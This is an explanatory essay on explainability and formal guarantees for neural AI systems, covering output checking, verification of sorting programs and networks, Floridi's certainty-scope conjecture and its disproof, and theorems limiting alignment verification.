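# Explainability and formal guarantees for opaque AI systems

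## What it means to check an output, verify a model or explain it

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how an AI system arrived at a result. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system, or one of its outputs, meets a precise definition of correctness. The AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s allowed for both, at least within narrow domains, because people had written the rules and could read them. The neural networks behind current chatbots and image generators can produce prose, code or pictures in response to almost any request, but nobody can prove in general that the results are correct. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable, and about whether explaining how the networks work could restore any of the guarantees.

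MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, is a standard example of the older kind. Its designers wrote its medical knowledge as explicit rules, and a doctor could ask which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A person can read such rules one at a time, and a logician can prove what follows from them together. Such a proof establishes what a system that follows the rules will do, but not whether the rules are medically sound.

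A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, or weights. Training repeatedly runs the calculation on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Small networks have thousands of weights and large language models have billions. Engineers choose the calculation and the training procedure, but no one writes the rule that the finished network follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The network is opaque even though its developers can print out every weight, because a single weight rarely means anything by itself, and even a whole neuron (one unit of the calculation) often responds to several unrelated concepts.

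People who ask whether they can rely on an opaque AI system may want to check an output, verify the model or explain it. Checking an output means testing it against a standard, whatever produced it. Verifying a model means proving that it has some property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody will ever try. Explaining a model means saying why it produced a given output. A person can check an output without an explanation, just as they can check a calculator's answer by hand without knowing how the calculator works. An explanation does not show that the output is correct, because it may explain why the model got it wrong.

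### One example: sorting a list

Sorting the list [8, 3, 5] gives [3, 5, 8]. A short program can check a proposed answer by confirming that no item is smaller than the one before it, and that the answer contains the same items as the original, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, the program would accept [1, 2, 3], which is in order but contains the wrong items.

*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) scored seven language models separately on order and contents, using lists of up to 256 items. On the simplest lists, Llama 3.1 scored 0.989 out of 1 for order but only 0.709 for contents, because it dropped items and added new ones. When asked to alphabetise number words such as "three" and "one", the best performer, o3-mini, often converted them to numerals and sorted those. These models date from early 2025 and their scores are now out of date, but a checker that tests both order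 and contents catches every one of these errors, whatever the source of the list.

Verifying a sorting program is a different task. The program's text has an exact meaning, which determines its behaviour on every list. Cohen and Sakaguchi (2024), in *A bargain for mergesorts*, verified several versions of mergesort, which splits a list, sorts the pieces and merges them. They used Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They replaced the merging step with one that joins the pieces end to end. A mergesort that keeps equal items in their original order should then return its input unchanged. For each version, they proved this and a technical condition, that the version builds its output only through a few permitted operations. Together, these imply that for every possible list the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input.

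Trying to prove a program correct can expose errors that years of use have missed. This happened with TimSort, which *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) describes as the default sort in Java, Python and Android. Researchers who tried to prove the Java version correct found that it relied on a false invariant, a condition that was meant to hold at every step but didn't. The code used that condition to decide how much working space to reserve, so they could construct a list that made it crash. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) then gave another example, in which a specially built input needed room for 50 stretches of sorted data and Java had reserved room for 49. Such inputs are very unlikely to occur by chance. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) presents a version with a proof. It always matters which property has been verified, since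 a proof that a sorting program never crashes would not show that its output is in order.

A neural network can also learn to sort. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models, to sort ten different whole numbers between 0 and 50. It receives the jumbled list, a separator and as much of the sorted list as exists so far, and predicts the next number. The training set held 150,000 lists, out of about 4.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible ones. The network learned to sort accurately, but training only measures average error on a sample, so it doesn't prove that the network sorts every list correctly. A machine that tests a billion lists a second could check them all in about a year and a half. A language model can't be checked this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000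 word-pieces allows around 10<sup>470</sup> prompts of just a hundred pieces.

This network can be explained. It uses attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text and draws information from the positions with the most weight. McDougall, who devised the original version as a puzzle, found that one set of the network's weights directs attention to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and another set copies that number to the output. The network sorts the list by repeating these two steps.

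The explanation is good but falls short of a proof. Urdshals and Urdshals broke the network's performance down by type of step and found that it did much worse where the next number was far above the current one. Each type of large jump that occurred in the training data made up less than half a percent of it. The average loss (a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer less probability) was 0.30 to 0.62 on these jumps, against 0.02 to 0.04 on common steps. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the right number of roughly 54 to 74% on the large jumps and about 97% on common steps. In some of these rare cases, the attention weights no longer favoured nearer numbers over more distant ones, although the explanation requires them to.

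### Specifications, soundness and completeness

Output checking and model verification both need a specification, which states precisely what counts as a correct output for each input. For sorting, the specification is that the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input.

A checker has soundness if it never approves anything incorrect, and completeness if it never rejects anything correct. A checker that tests only for order is complete but unsound, since it lets [1, 2, 3] through as the answer for [8, 3, 5]. One that tests order and contents but also turns away any list with a repeated number is sound but incomplete, because [3, 3, 5] may be exactly right. Either property is trivial to get alone. Reject everything and the checker is sound; approve everything and it is complete. Where errors are dangerous, a sound checker that sometimes rejects good work is usually the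 better bargain, provided it doesn't reject so much that people stop using it. (Confusingly, Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, the share of a behaviour that an explanation accounts for.)

Soundness is always relative to a specification, and specifications get harder to write as outputs get more complex. For a simple output, one sentence can be the whole specification, such as "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633." Anyone given 89 and 97 can check the answer by multiplying them, even if finding them took a while.

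A program's specification has to cover cases that the people writing it may not have thought of. *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* describes an attempt to verify a standard Java component that stores items in a chain. The attempt showed that the code did not properly handle integer overflow, which happens when a count exceeds the largest number its storage can hold. Somebody has to decide what should happen in that case and write it down before there is anything to prove, and in that project failed proofs helped show what the specification lacked.

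If a user asks for an essay giving a fair account of the causes of the First World War, software can check the length, the spelling and perhaps whether each quotation appears in the book cited. Those checks give real guarantees, but the reader cares about fairness and good judgement about causes, which have no agreed formula, and two competent historians may mark the same essay differently. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, finds the same mix of checkable and uncheckable properties in the word "safety", which participants used for anything from a car never exceeding the speed limit to the hope that bad things do not happen. It adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form. A machine can check even an enormously intricate mathematical proof line by line,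 so length and difficulty do not determine whether an output can be checked.

### Formal and statistical guarantees

When a proof isn't feasible, testing can support a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on the failure rate inferred from samples. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures on *n* independently drawn inputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

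By the rule of three, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* tests less than one time in twenty. If a sorter correctly sorts 3,000 test lists, the bound is therefore about one failure in 1,000 lists. That may be enough for a hobby project, but a service with the same bound that handles ten million requests a day could still fail nearly ten thousand times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and no number of tests can lower it to zero.

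The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a second version of their network on lists whose numbers lay close together, and its loss was considerably larger on lists with ordinary spacing. However many tests the network passed on the closely spaced lists, they would not have supported a bound for lists with ordinary spacing. Nor does the bound cover inputs built deliberately to cause a failure, as in the TimSort crashes, because those are not drawn at random. *Science of Safe AI* lists both rare events and shifting inputs as limits of probabilistic methods.

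A formal guarantee has neither problem, because it covers the worst case within its stated set of inputs. But the workshop report describes such guarantees as generally hard to obtain, partly because the methods scale badly and partly because they need assumptions about the environment. For example, a proof that a braking system always responds in time doesn't apply in rain if it assumes dry roads.

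### Kolmogorov complexity

One more idea comes from the theory of computation. Compare two strings of 32 characters:

abababababababababababababababab

k7x0k3md9w7trb5ye8h0c2vf6uujn4lg

A very short program can produce the first string by printing "ab" sixteen times. For the second, there seems to be no shorter program than one that contains the whole string and prints it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, so the contrast becomes sharp for long strings. A million characters of repeated "ab" need a program barely longer than the one above, whereas a typical random string of a million characters needs a program about as long as itself.

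A very large object can therefore have low complexity. A table pairing every jumbled list of ten numbers with its sorted version would have tens of quadrillions of rows, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is small because a few lines of code can generate it. No program can compute the exact Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one prints the object fails because some run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity, since a shorter description may exist. Kolmogorov complexity matters here because the philosopher Luciano Floridi used it in his conjecture that certainty shrinks as scope grows.

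### Kinds of explanation

Some researchers try to build models that people can read from the start. For existing models, a common approach is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, explains the model's behaviour. Many of these methods are feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a rejected loan application, for example, "income" might get a large score and "age" a small one. Barez and colleagues note that attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output.

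Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer that computation from a trained network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values that arise as it runs. The result is typically a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour, together with the connections along which information flows. In the sorting network, the weights that direct attention and the weights that copy a number form a circuit.

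*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes this field from the others by its reliance on intervention. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher disables a component, for instance by replacing its output with zero or with its average value, and observes what changes. A component is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it degrades that behaviour, and a circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled. These results need careful interpretation. When Urdshals and Urdshals ablated one of the two attention heads (the units that carry out attention) in their second network, accuracy did not change but the loss rose slightly, apparently because the head had been making correct predictions a little more confident. In larger networks, other components sometimes compensate for the missing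 one, so an ablation can make an important component seem unimportant.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. An explanation can sound right, and even predict the outputs, without being faithful. For example, someone could say that the sorting network swaps neighbouring numbers until none are out of order, as a well-known textbook method does. That explanation would predict nearly every answer correctly, but it would be false because the network doesn't swap anything. Researchers often count a circuit as faithful if it passes the ablation tests for both necessity and sufficiency, and some now score faithfulness by degrees. Perfect scores are uncommon, and Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

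## The conjecture that certainty shrinks as scope grows

In 2025, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a formula for something people in the field had long recognised informally, that provably correct AI systems are narrow, while broad ones make mistakes. He conjectured that this tension is a permanent limit on AI systems of every design, and he invited others to prove or refute it.

### The formula and its correction

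Floridi treats an AI system *M* as a device that receives an input *x* from a set *I* of possible inputs and returns an output from a set *O* of possible outputs. For each input, the specification gives the correct output, Spec(*x*). He defines the system's certainty by its worst case:

*C*(*M*) = 1 − (the largest value of Pr[*M*(*x*) ≠ Spec(*x*)] over all *x* in *I*)

The certainty *C* is 1 minus the probability of an error on the input where the system is most likely to be wrong. A chatbot that answers one question correctly only 30% of the time has a certainty of 0.3, even if it answers every other question correctly 99% of the time.

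Scope is the sum of two Kolmogorov complexities, one for the set of possible inputs and one for the set of possible outputs:

*S*(*M*) = *K*(*I*) + *K*(*O*)

The conjecture is that there is a constant *k* between 0 and 1, the same for every system, such that

*C*(*M*) · *S*(*M*) ≤ *k*

for all "sufficiently expressive" systems. On a graph of certainty against scope, this limit is a hyperbola, so doubling the scope halves the highest certainty a system can have. Floridi draws two corollaries. If a system has perfect certainty (*C* = 1), its scope is at most *k*. If its scope is greater than *k*, its certainty is below 1. Logically these are the same statement, but he uses one to describe symbolic AI and the other to describe generative AI.

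This is the corrected version. Immediato (2025), in *Epistemic Trade-Off*, a short critique of the conjecture, quotes the original formula as 1 − *C*(*M*) · *S*(*M*) ≥ *k*, which can be read in two ways. Under the usual order of operations, it rearranges to *C* · *S* ≤ 1 − *k*, which is the corrected formula with a different name for the constant. If Floridi meant 1 − *C* as a single factor, then error times scope must be at least *k*, and the smallest possible error is *k*/*S*, which falls as scope grows, the opposite of what he was arguing. This reading would also rule out any perfect system, however narrow, because an error of zero makes the left side zero. Floridi credits Alberto Messina with showing him the mistakes in the earlier formulation, and he published a correction in *Philosophy & Technology*, where the conjecture had appeared.

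### The work behind the conjecture

Floridi proposes the inequality without deriving it. He points to four bodies of existing work that seem to him to suggest the same constraint, but none of them implies the conjecture, though all resemble it.

Research on knowledge representation found that richer languages make reasoning slower. In the 1980s, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque compared two small languages for describing categories of things. In the simpler one, a program can quickly decide whether one category includes another. Adding a single construct made the same question co-NP-hard, which means computer scientists expect some cases to take exponentially long. A program that reasons in the richer language may take years to answer, but its answer will still be correct.

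The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, concern averages over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen the yes-or-no answers to 900 out of 1,000 questions. If every pattern of answers to the other 100 is equally likely, any method of guessing gets 50 of them right on average, so no method is best across all problems. But Floridi's formula applies to a system with one specification, such as a sorting program, which only has to sort.

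Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory comes closer, because it links complexity to error by a formula. Suppose a learner has *H* candidate rules, at least one of them perfect, and picks any rule that fits all *n* training examples. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, a given rule with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is less than *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. The chance that any such rule fits them all is therefore below *He*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>. Keeping this under 5% takes about (ln *H* + 3)/ε examples. For an error rate of 1%, that is 300 examples if there is only one rule and nearly 70,000 if there are 2<sup>1000</sup>. A more complex set of candidates therefore requires more data for the same accuracy. But for any given set, enough data makes the error arbitrarily small, which is incompatible with a fixed *k*. The error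 rate in PAC theory is also an average over inputs drawn the same way as the training data, whereas *C* depends on the single worst input.

Floridi's remaining parallel is that, in practice, complex AI systems are hard to verify completely by formal methods. This difficulty affects whether anyone can prove a system correct, but *C* measures whether it is correct, and a system that nobody can verify might still never make a mistake.

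### What Floridi concludes about design and explanation

Floridi advises combining the two kinds of system, which is sensible whether or not the conjecture is true. A small verified core handles the part of the task that needs guarantees, and a monitored learned system around it handles open-ended inputs. In a hospital, a language model might read a doctor's notes and propose a dose, while a short verified program rejects any dose above a fixed limit. This would guarantee that no patient gets more than the limit, but not that the dose is right. Immediato (2026), in *Epistemic Gain in M–Space*, describes something similar in power transmission and autonomous transport, where operators are keeping their deterministic controllers and adding AI layers to them.

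Floridi also argues that if broad systems are unavoidably fallible, the search for a single definitive explanation of each output or error may be misguided. In a complex system, no single factor fully determines the outcome, and some statistical element always remains. He would rather have developers be open about their assumptions and uncertainty, and give truthful general rationales that let people understand how the system operates and judge the remaining risk.

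Fallibility alone doesn't support this conclusion. The Java version of TimSort was fallible, yet its crashes had a definitive explanation: a false invariant made the code reserve too little space. Conversely, a table of correct answers compiled by brute force would never be wrong, but it would not show why any answer was right. Even a language model's output has a complete cause, consisting of the weights, the prompt, the random numbers used in sampling and the order of the arithmetic. But a record of the whole calculation runs to billions of steps, too many for anyone to read. Whether a shorter account could be definitive depends on how much of the calculation people can leave out without misdescribing it. Even a true limit on accuracy would not answer that question. Floridi's preference for general rationales may turn out to be right, but it needs evidence about explanations.

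Floridi presents the conjecture as a testable hypothesis that seems to capture a deep constraint, and he says it is important to eventually prove or refute it. He writes that a proof would establish a law-like limit on what AI can do, and that a refinement might show how much certainty a system must give up for a given scope. He considers an outright refutation, for instance by an AI system that breaks the inequality, the most startling possibility. Because the inequality covers every sufficiently expressive system, with one constant for all of them, a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

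### Immediato's first objections

Immediato, who has worked on rail and autonomous transport systems, first objected in the summer of 2025 that engineers could not use the formula. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate *S* for a real system and use it to determine how much certainty is possible. Compression gives estimates, but they depend on the compression method, and he considers them unsuitable for safety-critical work, where an auditor must be able to check the numbers.

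He also objected that Floridi treats an AI system as if it had a certainty and a scope of its own. In practice both depend on the people who supervise the system and the conditions in which it runs, which change over time and have no term in the formula. One could reply that *M* could include both a diagnostic model and the doctor who reviews its results, with *C* as the certainty of the pair. But doctors get tired, learn from experience and may come to trust the model too much, so *M* would not stay the same mechanism for long. The objection therefore counts somewhat against using the formula in practice, but it doesn't show that the formula is false.

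Immediato wanted a model with separate terms for algorithm performance, the influence of human oversight and the difficulties of real conditions. His 2026 paper proposes a score, Epistemic Gain, for comparing benefits, oversight effort and risk over time. The score might help a railway decide whether an AI layer is worth having. It doesn't set a limit on what AI systems can do, so it doesn't replace the conjecture.

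The point about computability is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians often prove things about incomputable quantities, including that no program can compute *K*. Immediato wrote in this first paper that the formulation could not be tested or applied, "or even proven or disproven", but by December 2025 he had disproved it without computing *S* for any system.

### The disproof

Immediato (2025) disproved the corrected formula in *No Universal Hyperbola*. Floridi had not said which of the two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity he meant, so Immediato refuted the conjecture for both. Floridi had also not defined "sufficiently expressive", so Immediato took the conjecture to cover any system that has finite, non-empty sets of inputs and outputs and returns some output for every input.

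Prefix complexity allows only self-delimiting programs. No valid program may be the opening part of another, so a computer that reads the bits one at a time can detect where the program ends. If 0110 is a valid program, for example, then 01101 can't be. The empty program is the opening part of every other program, so if it were valid, no other program could be, and the computer could not be general-purpose. Every valid program therefore has at least one bit, so *K*(*I*) and *K*(*O*) are each at least 1, and *S* is at least 2 bits.

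A pocket calculator that never makes a mistake has a certainty of 1 and a scope of at least 2, so *C* · *S* is at least 2. Since *k* is less than 1, the calculator breaks the bound, however few sums it can do. So does any system that is right at least half the time on its worst input, because ½ × 2 is already more than *k*. If the conjecture were true, no system, whether a light switch or a chatbot, could have a certainty of one half or more. The formula therefore fails for the narrow, reliable systems that Floridi wanted to contrast with generative AI. It would also rule out his verified core, since perfect certainty would require a scope of less than one bit.

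Immediato's argument for the other version, plain complexity, rules out allowing a larger *k* as a repair. The formula still needs some adjustment of this sort because, as he points out, *S* is in bits and *k* is a pure number.

Plain complexity drops the requirement that programs be self-delimiting. The empty program may then be valid, so the argument can no longer rely on the two-bit minimum. There are only 1,023 programs of nine bits or fewer, counting the empty one, so at most 1,023 objects have a complexity of nine bits or less. Infinitely many finite sets could serve as *O*, so some must have a complexity above nine bits. The same reasoning works for any other threshold.

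Immediato then builds his counterexample in this order:

1. Choose any finite set of inputs *I*.
2. Choose a set of outputs *O* that is complex enough to make *K*(*I*) + *K*(*O*) greater than *k*.
3. Write down any specification that assigns an output in *O* to each input in *I*.
4. Define the system as a table of that specification, which looks up the input and returns the output listed beside it.

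The table is finite, so a computer can run it. The table matches its specification by definition, so *C* = 1 and *C* · *S* = *S*, which is greater than *k*.

These steps also work when *k* is 1 or greater. For a *k* of one million, a set of outputs with a complexity above one million is a counterexample. The inequality therefore fails for any fixed constant, and converting units doesn't fix it. The construction also works for prefix complexity, because there too only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length.

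Floridi's claim covers all sufficiently expressive systems, so even a contrived counterexample, such as a system defined to match its own specification, refutes it. The mergesorts that Cohen and Sakaguchi verified provide natural counterexamples. They are correct on every list, and when they are limited to lists of bounded length to make the sets finite, they have a certainty of 1 and a scope of at least 2 bits under prefix complexity.

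The phrase "sufficiently expressive" remains undefined. Floridi could define it to exclude lookup tables, calculators and sorting programs. The conjecture would then no longer cover the finite symbolic systems that motivated it, as Immediato notes, and the corollary about perfectly certain systems would apply to few systems. A definition that excluded every system capable of perfect accuracy would make the conjecture true only by assuming its conclusion.

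The same counterexamples also apply to other measures of certainty. Immediato shows that the result holds for any accuracy score that lies between 0 and 1 and gives a perfect system a 1, including scores that use an average instead of Floridi's worst case or allow a margin of error.

### What C and S measure

The definitions have problems that would remain even if someone found a better inequality to put them in.

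For a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input, *C* can only be 0 or 1. Such a system is either always right or always wrong on a given input, so a single error makes the worst-case error probability 1 and the certainty 0. A spam filter that misfiles one email in a trillion therefore has the same certainty as one that misfiles every email.

When a system's outputs are random, its certainty can fall between 0 and 1, which can produce odd results. Suppose a language model takes a test of 100 questions. On 99 of them it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. On the last it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer 0.6. If the model picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, it gets 89.5 questions right on average and has a certainty of 0.4. If it always picks the most probable answer, it gets 99 right, but its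 certainty falls to 0 because it gets the last one wrong every time. Most users would prefer the second setting despite its lower certainty.

*S* has a worse problem, because a large set can have a very short description. A chatbot's possible outputs include every string up to some maximum length *N*. A program that lists them all needs only the alphabet, *N* and a loop. Even if *N* is a million, it takes only about 20 bits to write down, so *K*(*O*) is small. The same is true of the set of all images of a given size. By this measure, a text generator's outputs are about as simple as a calculator's.

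A device that prints one particular string of a million random bits, whatever the user types, has only one possible output, but the shortest program for that output is about a million bits long. Its scope is therefore thousands of times greater than the chatbot's. If the specification calls for that string every time, its certainty is also 1. *S* measures how hard it is to describe the sets of inputs and outputs, which has little to do with how much a system can handle. Immediato complains that the formula lowers a system's certainty just because its scope is large, whether or not there is evidence that it makes more errors. This complaint is even more serious if scope doesn't correspond to breadth.

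Measuring scope by the number of possible inputs and outputs would be closer to the word's ordinary meaning. The chatbot would then have an enormous scope and the device with one output almost none. The inequality would still fail, because a verified mergesort correctly sorts every possible list, and there are far more lists than anyone could test.

Spec(*x*) also allows only one correct output for each input. The earlier task of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 already has two, "89 and 97" and "97 and 89", and a request for a translation or a picture of a horse has countless acceptable results. A natural fix is for the specification to give a set of acceptable outputs and to count an error only when the system's output falls outside it. But if the set includes a refusal to answer, a system that refuses everything has perfect certainty, so the definition would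 also need a measure of usefulness. A system that withholds every output a sound checker rejects would also have perfect certainty, even if it hardly ever answered. For an essay on the causes of the First World War, nobody can write down the set of acceptable outputs, so *C* is undefined rather than low.

The last problem is that *C* measures only whether a system is right, whereas Floridi set out to capture demonstrable certainty, the kind that comes with a proof. A program could be given maps and asked whether four colours are enough to colour each one so that no two neighbouring countries match. If it always printed "yes", it would already have been correct for every ordinary map in 1900, so *C* would have been 1, although nobody could prove it. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they changed what people were entitled to believe about such a program,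 but *C* would still have been 1.

### What survives, and what a better formula would need

The disproof refutes one formula, but it leaves intact most of the evidence for the informal idea that people lose guarantees as they ask AI systems to do more, which never depended on Kolmogorov complexity. That idea needs more careful wording, because breadth alone does not rule out guarantees. CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Coq, translates almost any C program into lower-level code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Its inputs and outputs are about as varied as those of a language model that writes code. The proof was possible because Leroy could state exactly what a correct translation is, and because he and his colleagues designed the compiler with the proof in mind. A language model that writes code from a vague English request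 has neither advantage.

Floridi's conjecture loosely resembles a true statement, that a system must be wrong on some input if its full description is shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of its specification, apart from a small fixed allowance for the choice of programming language. This is because a system that matches its specification on every input is itself a description of that specification. For example, if coin tosses determine the answers to a million yes-or-no questions, then almost certainly no system much smaller than a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, can get them all right. This is a real trade-off between size and correctness, and it depends on the complexity of the task, which *S* ignores. But it doesn't explain the present difficulty with neural networks. Sorting has a very short specification, and a network with billions of weights has plenty of room for it, yet training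 such a network to sort would not produce a proof that it always sorts correctly.

A formula that captures the loss Floridi had in mind would have to account for the effort that proof requires. One way is to set a limit, such as a trillion steps for a proof-checking program, and define a system's certainty as the highest success rate, on its worst input, that anyone could prove within that limit. The program that always prints "yes" to the map question would then have a certainty of 1 only if the limit were high enough for a proof of the four-colour theorem. Scope would have to reflect how hard the task is, and the formula would have to apply only to systems of a stated kind and size, because a table or a mergesort would otherwise be a counterexample. Whether certainty in this sense must fall as networks grow depends on how hard they are to verify.

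## Proving a network correct: theorems and solver results

Two theorems limit what a verification program can do. Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, and a 2017 result applies to neural networks built from a common kind of neuron. Both concern methods that must work in every case, so they don't rule out a proof about one particular network. Solvers now routinely produce such proofs for small networks, though usually for properties much weaker than correctness.

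### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input, not on its code. For example, sorting every list correctly is a semantic property. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given semantic property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or all programs lack.

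The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always determine whether a program sorts correctly. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, ignores its result and sorts the list with a verified mergesort. The new program sorts correctly if Q eventually stops, and returns nothing if Q runs forever. The tester could then be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

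Rice's theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but it doesn't prevent proofs about particular ones, such as the mergesorts that Cohen and Sakaguchi verified. It also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. Some idealised transformers, such as those with unlimited room for intermediate steps, can simulate any program, so the theorem covers them. A deployed language model has a fixed context window (the maximum length of text it can take in) and stores its numbers to a fixed precision, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a program could in principle test them all. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that strict undecidability doesn't extend to such models. But there are far too many inputs to test in practice, so a practical verifier must do much better than trying every one.

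### Why verifying ReLU networks is hard

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *x*), which replaces a neuron's weighted sum with zero if it is negative. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an influential algorithm for verifying such networks. It also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given ranges makes a network's outputs break a linear condition, such as "output 1 is larger than output 2". A violating input is easy to confirm by running the network, but no algorithm can quickly find one, or prove that none exists, in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

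Networks can be this hard to verify because they can encode logic puzzles. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes max(0, *b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 if the statement "*a* or not-*b* or *c*" is false, and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each statement in a puzzle, the outputs add up to zero exactly when every statement is true. A few more neurons can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with the many scheduling and circuit-design problems that reduce to them.

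The theorem describes the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles had a solution. Four of the thirteen tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks, with less than two minutes for each network.

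Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so the theorem doesn't cover them. There is little reason to expect them to be easier to verify, since they also multiply activations together, which ReLU networks don't.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines these results into a trilemma about certifying that an AI system is "aligned", meaning that it meets some formal standard of behaviour over all its inputs. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of soundness (no misaligned system passes), completeness (no aligned system fails) and tractability (running time grows only polynomially with the number of weights), but not all three. A solver that works through every case is sound and complete but may take exponential time. A program that computes cautious bounds is sound and tractable but rejects some aligned systems. A program that approves every system is complete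 and tractable but not sound.

Two arguments support the trilemma. One is that a sound and complete verifier can't be fast, which follows from NP-completeness if P ≠ NP. The other is that a sound and fast verifier can't be complete, because it can test only a limited number of inputs in the time it has.

Agarwal illustrates the argument about test inputs with a system that has a single adjustable number, the threshold θ. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the system outputs 1 if the input is above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, yet their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical results from both systems, so it must either certify both, which makes it unsound,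 or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

However, a verifier given the standard would test 0.05, where the system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and the system with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. Agarwal also derives a general bound on how many aligned systems a verifier must miss. The derivation requires the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems to depend on where the verifier has placed its tests, whereas real verifiers have the specification before they start.

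A bigger problem is that the proof assumes two systems with identical outputs on the tested inputs must get identical verdicts. That holds for a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and measures the verifier's speed against the number of weights. Such a verifier doesn't need to test anything, because it can read 0.04 from the weights of one system and 0.06 from those of the other, and compare each with 0.05. It is sound, complete and fast for this family of systems, so the example used to illustrate the trilemma is a counterexample to it.

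If P ≠ NP, the trilemma still holds for ReLU networks in general, because NP-completeness alone establishes it. But the claim that there are two independent barriers fails. Agarwal writes that the limit on test inputs would remain even if P = NP, but in that case a verifier that read the weights could check linear properties of any ReLU network in polynomial time and without error.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, whose output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation, which uses the network's weights, certified that this holds throughout a box covering 49% of that region. The box contains infinitely many points, so testing could not have checked them all. The method was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Loose bounds are a likelier explanation than the limit on test inputs, which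 Agarwal takes this result to confirm. The property may also be false somewhere in the region, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

This matters for who gets access to a model's internals. The proof applies to an outside auditor who can only send prompts. Such an auditor can obtain a statistical guarantee but in practice can't prove anything about untried prompts. Somebody with the weights can at least attempt such a proof, but having the weights may not be enough. The threshold system is easy only because its one weight is the answer. No single weight in a language model shows whether the model is safe, and working that out from billions of weights may take an impractical amount of computation.

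### An incompleteness argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims more broadly that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, however much computing power it has. Hasan encodes an interaction (the input, the system's output and the policy it should follow) as a bit string, *x*. The theorem is that, once *n* is large enough, any given sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* is greater than *n*".

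The proof adapts an argument Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a proof system could establish such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of a statement of this form, and print its *x*. The program would have to contain the rules of the proof system, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes 20. It would therefore describe *x* in about 10,020 bits, although the system had proved that every description of *x* is longer than a million bits.

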